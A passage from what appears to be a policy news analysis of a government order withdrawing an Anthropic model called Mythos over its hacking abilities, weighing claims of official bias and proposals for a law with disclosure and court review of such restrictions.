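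The secrecy also makes it easier to suspect that officials had a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been trying since February to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Still, Amazon's involvement suggests that officials did not invent the danger. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, as Anthropic claimed, acting against one company would not have protected anyone from a criminal willing to switch models.

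The two sides disagree less about whether the government should have the power to restrict models. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review. To address criminal misuse, such a law would need to define how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a withdrawal, and apply that test to every developer whose model can do the same damage.
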